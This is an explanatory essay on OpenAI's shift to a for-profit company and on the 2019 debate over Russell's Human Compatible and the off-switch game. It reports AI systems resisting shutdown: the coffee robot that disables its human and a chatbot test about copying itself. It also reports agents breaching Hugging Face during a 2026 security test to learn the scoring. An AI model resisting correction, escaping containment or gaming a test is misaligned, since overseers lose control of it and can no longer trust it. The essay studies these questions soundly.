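OpenAI's assurance about products was the first to fail. In 2019 the company said it could do the most good by focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion. Vice also misjudged OpenAI's commercial prospects, calling it unclear how the technology would ever generate enough value to pay investors.

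The board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, citing a lack of confidence in him. As OpenAI had described, the directors could do this without asking investors. But Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to abolish the profit cap and the nonprofit's control. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the cap. Altman argued that capping profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Critics answered that if OpenAI no longer expected enormous profits,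 the cap would not hurt investors, who would then have no reason to want it removed.

The change took effect on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and held shares worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation. Those shares were 26% of the company. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), or roughly ten times the $13 billion or so it had invested since 2019.

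Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI ends up earning. Let C be the most that the company could have owed all its investors and employees under their caps, and W the total value it creates. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received W − C once W exceeded C. Now it gets 0.26W, leaving aside its right to further shares. The old rules were better for the nonprofit if W is more than about 1.35 times C. If W were 100 times C, the sort of success OpenAI spoke of in 2019, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the value instead of 26%. The critics who feared that the limit would not last were right, and its removal matters most if OpenAI has the extreme success the limit was designed for.

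The Foundation is nevertheless very rich. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.025% of those holdings. Its grantmaking has since sped up, and the Chinese news site ifeng reported in December 2026 that it had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months. The Foundation's independence from the company is more doubtful. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but in April 2026 all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes OpenAI as in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

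Musk took the charge of betrayal to court in 2024, suing Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with DeepMind. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

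The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. Brockman's testimony bears on the jibe about inurement. He sat on the nonprofit's board when it created the company, and he testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

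OpenAI filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported that Altman put the sale on hold in September, saying that safety and alignment came first. The delay is consistent with the promise to put the mission ahead of returns, although it costs investors much less than the total loss that OpenAI had told them, in the purple box, to accept.

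## Human Compatible and the sceptics of AI risk, October to December 2019

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, whereas Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, was mostly about the risk of losing control of AI. Russell blamed this risk on what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, he argued that people can't specify what they want completely and correctly, or foresee the harm a superhuman machine would do in pursuing the wrong objective. Rohin Shah's summary of the book for the Alignment Newsletter repeats its comparison with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his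 daughter.

Russell's main present-day example was social media. He argued that algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to change what users wanted, because it is easier to pick content that users with more extreme and predictable views will click on. Scott Alexander praised the book in his *Book Review*, but he doubted this part. He pointed to recent studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, though some people told him that older versions had been worse. If Alexander was right, Russell's argument about future machines still stands, but without some of its best present-day evidence.

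Russell argued that people could not rely on switching off a misbehaving machine, because a sufficiently capable one would anticipate this and prevent it. It would not need to fear death to do so, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it if someone has switched it off.

Russell therefore proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. They treat an order as evidence of what their owner wants. In Alexander's example, an AI asked for paperclips starts turning its owner's dog into them, and the owner lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that it has misunderstood and lets the owner turn it off.

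### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, had already worked out the mathematics. In the paper's model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth 0.

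Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot keeps its off switch working because doing so serves its own objective.

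The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the action is good, and p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p, so:

gain from waiting = 10(1 − p)

At p = 1 the gain is zero. The robot already knows what the person will decide, and has no reason to ask.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth only 10(p − e). Waiting then beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The last column below assumes the person is wrong 10% of the time.

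| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait, person never wrong | Wait, person wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 99% confident would thus override this person. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would also override the person. Shah reports that the researcher Ryan Carey objected that an off switch is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having correct beliefs about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, added that a robot loses its uncertainty as it learns and then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective.

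Russell answered that the machine should never completely rule out any possible preference. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computing, and he regarded both objections as serious only if the robot's beliefs were badly wrong. That is a large exception, since that is when people would most want the switch. Designers also can't make the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use.

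The original game also assumed that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, dropped this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of an operating system, but only the user knows which version is installed. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, but 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant with the right objective, working for a perfectly rational user, sometimes does better by acting without asking. This complicates Russell's proposal, because a superhuman machine would usually know a lot that its owner didn't.

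### The sceptics' arguments and Russell's replies

Many sceptics said that AGI was too distant to worry about, as Andrew Ng had when he compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's own timeline for AGI of around eighty years, which Russell considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

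The asteroid example shows that a distant danger can deserve early work, but astronomers would know what they were trying to deflect. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, made this point in a debate on Facebook that autumn. He said that without even the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that one doesn't need to know how a future machine will achieve its objective to see that a wrong objective would be a problem.

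That debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published in *Scientific American* on 26 September. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of primates. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they would have no survival instinct unless someone gave them one.

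*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the Facebook comments in which Russell replied after LeCun shared the article. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Russell described a toy mathematical world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no emotions. Zador objected that real people would retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves, so killing them would rarely be the best plan. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. Russell was right that a machine can resist people without a drive to dominate,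 but Zador had a fair point that a toy example can't show how likely this is.

LeCun's stronger argument was that engineers would fix faults as they arose. He compared building a superintelligent machine without safeguards to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. He said people could add terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaved, much as laws restrain companies, and could build specialised machines to stop a rogue one. He expected some mistakes, noting that early jetliners had lost their wings. As an example of correction, he said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier.

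Russell thought this example proved his own point. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and changed it only after the harm appeared. He added that fossil-fuel companies, which he saw as machines for maximising profit, had anticipated global warming decades earlier and still outmanoeuvred everyone who wanted to stop them.

Yoshua Bengio, who had blamed science fiction for the alarm of 2014, now took a position between the two sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. He also pointed out that as AI systems become more powerful, their errors do more damage and leave less time to react. The main disagreement seems to be over whether people could recover from such errors. LeCun's method has worked for aircraft because engineers can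 learn from a crash and improve the next aircraft. It would fail only if an early mistake with AI left nobody able to correct it. LeCun thought such an accident very unlikely, but Russell did not think anyone had shown that it was.

LeCun and Zador also complained that talk of a robot takeover distracts people from more likely harms, including autonomous weapons, unemployment and inequality. They gave no evidence that concern about a takeover had reduced work on these other harms. Russell saw the social-media algorithms as an early case of the fault he warned about, so for him the two kinds of work overlapped. The overlap doesn't cover everything on LeCun and Zador's list, since a weapon that does exactly what its owner wants can still be terrible. Bengio also worried that greedy people would use AI to gain power, which would not require superintelligence.

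In the *New York Times* article *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, criticised Russell's idea of intelligence. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell replied that a machine couldn't be generally intelligent and still lack common sense. Its goals, Mitchell argued, would develop with its understanding through life in human society, and its values and social judgment would temper those goals. Mitchell admitted having no proof of this, and expected general AI to take many decades, if not centuries.

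Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by saying that a machine can understand that its plan causes problems for people and still go ahead, because its objective gives those problems no weight. Making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17. Mitchell would presumably reply that a general intelligence is not like a car with an address typed in, though neither of them had such a machine to point to.

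The participants in the Facebook exchange at least answered one another directly. A later assessment, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, judged that the exchange had changed few minds and that there was much confusion on both sides.

### Reddit and the researchers

These arguments come from Facebook, magazines, newspapers and Russell's own list of his opponents' claims, and are not documented on r/MachineLearning. Some of its members very likely made them too, since most of the arguments are short and had circulated for years, but this is a guess. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the sceptics' objections into six groups, and the posts it cites include one by LeCun on Facebook and another on Twitter.

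Russell discussed the book on Reddit in an AMA on 16 December on r/books, a general forum for readers. The AMA's title described him as co-author of "the textbook". The announcement set aside two hours and invited questions on *Human Compatible* or anything else. It gave no reason for choosing r/books, so the choice doesn't show that Russell was avoiding r/MachineLearning or would have met hostility there. The announcement also doesn't show what people asked.

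A survey gives a better idea of what researchers thought. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Most of them probably answered before they could have read Russell's book.

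Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though the definition of safety had changed in between. The 2019 survey defined it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which LeCun could have agreed with. The result shows that most respondents were not hostile to safety research, but not that they accepted Russell's argument about loss of control. They also considered it less important than the American public did to keep AI aligned with human values.

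Asked about publication, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of work before releasing it (20% strongly, 39% somewhat). Only 22% thought that researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought that they must always share a general description of the methods. These results suggest that the anger at OpenAI for withholding GPT-2's weights was less representative of the field than it seemed in February. However, respondents generally wanted to encourage sharing models, and a respondent could favour ethical review and still think that OpenAI had handled its own badly.

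The survey and the forum attracted different people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a list of published authors and counted each respondent once. Respondents were somewhat more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and had less influential publication records. Anyone could join r/MachineLearning, where commenters chose the threads that interested or annoyed them and could post as often as they liked. If hostile members write more or win more votes, a forum can therefore look much more hostile than its members are.

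The survey's own weakness is that 83% of the people contacted did not take part. If all 524 respondents answered the question about safety, the 68% amounts to about 356 people, or 12% of everyone contacted. People who cared about safety may have been more likely to reply, although a lottery offering one respondent in ten a $250 gift card should have attracted some others. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* describes a later survey of researchers whose invitation mentioned only progress in the field. This can reduce the problem, because people learned that the survey would ask about human extinction only after they had started.

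Many researchers had probably never studied the case for loss-of-control risk closely enough to reject it on its merits. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction) argues that they dismissed it using rules of thumb that usually work. For instance, past predictions of technological doom had mostly been wrong, and nobody could test the claim by experiment. One reader who already knew the arguments still found six of these rules compelling. This explains how intelligent people on a forum could dismiss Russell without knowing his argument well.

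A more recent survey suggests that people can support safety work and still have doubts about AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both.

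### Where the leading figures stand in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind. Now at his own company, AMI Labs, he told *Fortune* in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). Later that month he said in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. He also said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, according to Park (2026) of the Korean site iNews24.

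LeCun blamed that year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software (Constantin, 2026, in *'I think he's completely deluded'*). The most serious was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. LeCun is right that the containment failed, but containment is one of the safeguards he expected competent engineers to get right. The agents had also broken in as a means to another goal, with no apparent urge to dominate anyone. This fits Russell's account. However, people could investigate and respond afterwards, as LeCun would have predicted.

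Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Russell's university, also remains a sceptic. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) quotes him calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and complaining about the harm it does when it dominates public debate.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, now uses much the same argument as Russell did in 2019. He said of AI systems that "They want to survive like we do". When a reporter questioned this, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would see the need to survive, but the reporter was unconvinced. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test behind such claims. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email saying that it was about to be shut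 down and how it might copy itself elsewhere. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot would try to survive unprompted. It is closer to Russell's coffee robot, which has a fixed objective that overrides everything else, and LeCun could still ask why anyone would deploy such a system.

Bengio's position has changed the most. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that has no goals of its own and could help keep other systems in check. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Russell signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. For Russell, this went further than *Human Compatible*, in which he had asked researchers to change how they built such machines.
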